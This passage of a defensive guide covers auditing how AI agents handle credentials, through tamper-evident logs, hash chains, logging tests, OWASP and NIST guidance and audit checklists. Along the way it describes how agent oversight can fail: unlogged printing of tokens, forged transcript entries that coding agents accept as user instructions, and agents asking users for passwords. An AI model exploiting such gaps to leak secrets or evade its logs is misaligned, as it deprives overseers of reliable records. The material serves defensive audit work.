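A program that reads its own environment variables leaves no file-access record, because the variables are already in its memory. Reading another program's variables on Linux requires opening a file, but this is normally recorded only if the operator has turned on auditing for it. If an operator sets a GitHub token as a variable in the sandbox, the vault's log will show one permitted read by the set-up program. The agent could then print the token a hundred times without adding an entry to that log. Only a search of the sandbox or the session log would find the exposed token.

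Some outside services keep poor records. They may log changes but not reads, name the account but not the token, or delete entries before the auditor sees them. The auditor can then check the condition on matching uses only against what the service recorded, and should report the rest as untested, because an empty record would otherwise look like a pass. Operators have more reason to use short-lived tokens with these services, since they might not notice if a stolen token is used.

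A log that the agent can alter is weak evidence of what happened. Li and colleagues list tamper-proof audit among the protections that operating systems have and agents lack, and note that the agent writes its own audit log. All three coding agents they tested loaded a forged transcript record as a user message when resuming a session. An intruder who can edit such a transcript could therefore forge a user instruction, which would mislead both the agent and a later investigator.

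A session log kept outside the sandbox, like the one in Anthropic's hosted service, is better evidence. But the harness still sends the events, so an attacker who controlled it could add false events or leave out real ones. The auditor can compare the session log with the broker's log and the network log, which other programs write.

### Keeping the logs reliable

Each program should immediately send its log entries to storage where it can add records but not change or delete them. The people who run the vault should not control the storage for its log, because then they could read a secret and remove the evidence. Someone else should also approve changes to the vault's logging settings.

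A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash includes the hash of the entry before it:

```
h(n) = SHA-256( h(n-1) followed by entry n )
```

If somebody edits or removes an entry in the middle of a hash-chained log, the hashes after it no longer match. But someone who can replace the whole log can recalculate the chain, and removing entries from the end leaves the remaining hashes valid. The operator should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a system that other people control. The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the program wrote it.

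*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. Separate storage and hash chains partly solve this for actions. Intent is harder because the record of why an agent acted is usually text the model wrote, and the model may be wrong or may have followed an outsider's instructions.

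A program should mask credentials before it saves a log entry, because backups and search tools may copy the text within minutes. The broker should also remove keys from any web addresses it records. A mask such as "[credential 17, version 3]" hides the value but lets the auditor see which credential to replace.

Clocks have to agree for the logs to show the order of events. Every system should record time in UTC from a common source, and the operator should measure any remaining differences between clocks. If the broker's clock is eight seconds behind the service's and the auditor allows a difference of only five, matching log entries by time will fail even for legitimate requests. The time should never come from the agent, because Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents accepted a time that a tool returned.

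### Testing that logging works

An empty log passes the check for forbidden reads, even if the log is empty because auditing was never turned on. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that auditing is off on a new Vault server until an administrator enables it. Someone who rebuilds a server in a hurry could forget this step, and the daily report would show no violations.

The operator should therefore cause known events every day and look for them in the logs:

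| Event | Entries that should appear |
|---|---|
| The broker uses a test credential | A vault read, a broker request and a use at the test server, linked by their identifiers |
| A sandbox identity tries to read the vault | A refused read and an alert |
| A sandbox connects to a blocked address | A blocked connection in the network log |
| A tool prints a canary | A masked value in the session log |

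If an entry is missing or late, the day's other checks are unreliable until someone finds out why. The operator should also compare the number of entries in each hour with normal traffic. If the broker forwarded 1,000 requests on a day when the vault logged no reads, either the logging is faulty or the broker is getting credentials from outside the vault. Kenney and colleagues didn't test whether their vault's audit logs were complete, so their results don't show whether these checks would work on that vault.

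The broker should refuse to attach a credential if it cannot write its log entry. A full disk could then stop every agent, so some operators may prefer to continue without a log. They should make that decision in advance and treat any unlogged period as untested.

The operator should run the logging test with the others after every configuration change, and also when the log storage changes. A new connector may send its credential in a field that the mask doesn't cover, and a query may return nothing because an update renamed a field. After each change, someone should also check for new exemptions from hashing, because an engineer may have turned hashing off to find a fault and forgotten to turn it back on.

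### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, covers agents' credentials in a list of risks and a more detailed standard. It drew up the list, which sets out the top ten risks for agents, with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The entry "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak credentials they inherited, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Descope, which sells identity software, quotes the list's advice to "issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" and to give each agent its own identity. Graylog's *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* summarises further advice to log agents' activity continuously and raise an alert when it is abnormal.

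The AI Security Verification Standard is more useful to an auditor. OWASP wrote each of its 191 requirements to be testable, sorted them into three levels, and recommends at least the second for most production systems. Under requirement 9.4.3 in version 1.0, the credentials agents use to identify themselves must rotate on a defined schedule. An auditor can check this by comparing the schedule with the dates in the vault's log. But an operator could meet this requirement while leaving every credential readable in the sandbox, so it doesn't replace the isolation checks.

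OWASP (2026) also announced that it had taken over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which says agents should be traceable, so that a company can see what they can access, what they did and why. The standard defines points in an agent platform where other software can enforce rules. Records made at those points may still miss requests from a script in the sandbox, so the operator would also need the broker and network logs.

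NIST has not yet set requirements for agents' credentials. Booth and colleagues propose a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents, including how to link each action to the agent that took it. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper received more than 600 formal responses.

NIST's article recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key. The client has to prove with each request that it holds the key. If the broker kept the key and the service supported DPoP, a thief who found the token in a log could not use it.

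The article also gives auditors two reasons to look closely at session logs. Users who tire of approval requests may click "allow" without reading, so several approvals recorded a second or two apart are a warning sign. The Model Context Protocol also lets agents ask users for more information, and an agent could use this to request a password. The protocol warns against such requests, but auditors can search the session logs to see whether they happen anyway.

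### Evidence for an audit

The auditor should get the original logs and run the queries independently, because a summary from the operator may leave out failed checks. The evidence should cover the whole audit period:

| Evidence | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| List of credentials, identities and connectors | It matches what the vault and the services actually contain |
| Access policy at the start and end, with approvals | The approved changes explain every difference |
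| The five logs, with hourly counts | There are no gaps, and the hash chain is intact |
| Logging settings and their history | Auditing and hashing stayed on, and exemptions are justified |
| Results of the daily checks | Someone explained every unmatched entry, with evidence |
| Results of logging tests and canary searches | Tests ran on schedule, and someone followed up the failures |
| Permissions for log storage | No agent, harness or vault administrator can change or delete entries |
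| Measured clock differences | They stayed within the tolerance used for matching |
| Rotation and revocation records | Old credentials no longer work at the service |
| List of services with incomplete records | The report marks the affected checks as untested |

Any of these findings should fail the audit:

- A sandbox or harness identity successfully read a secret from the vault.
- A raw credential that belongs in the vault appeared in the sandbox, the model's context or a log.
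- A vault read or a use at a service still has no explanation after the time allowed for investigating it.
- A canary stored only in the vault reached a service without passing through the broker, or nobody investigated the use of a planted one.
- Somebody changed the access policy without approval.
- The broker attached credentials while the vault's log or its own was off.
- An agent could change or delete the records of its own actions.

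If no broker works with a program and the operator lets the agent read a short-lived token instead, the operator should list that exception before the audit. The auditor can then check the token's permissions and lifetime, but should not describe that agent's credentials as isolated.
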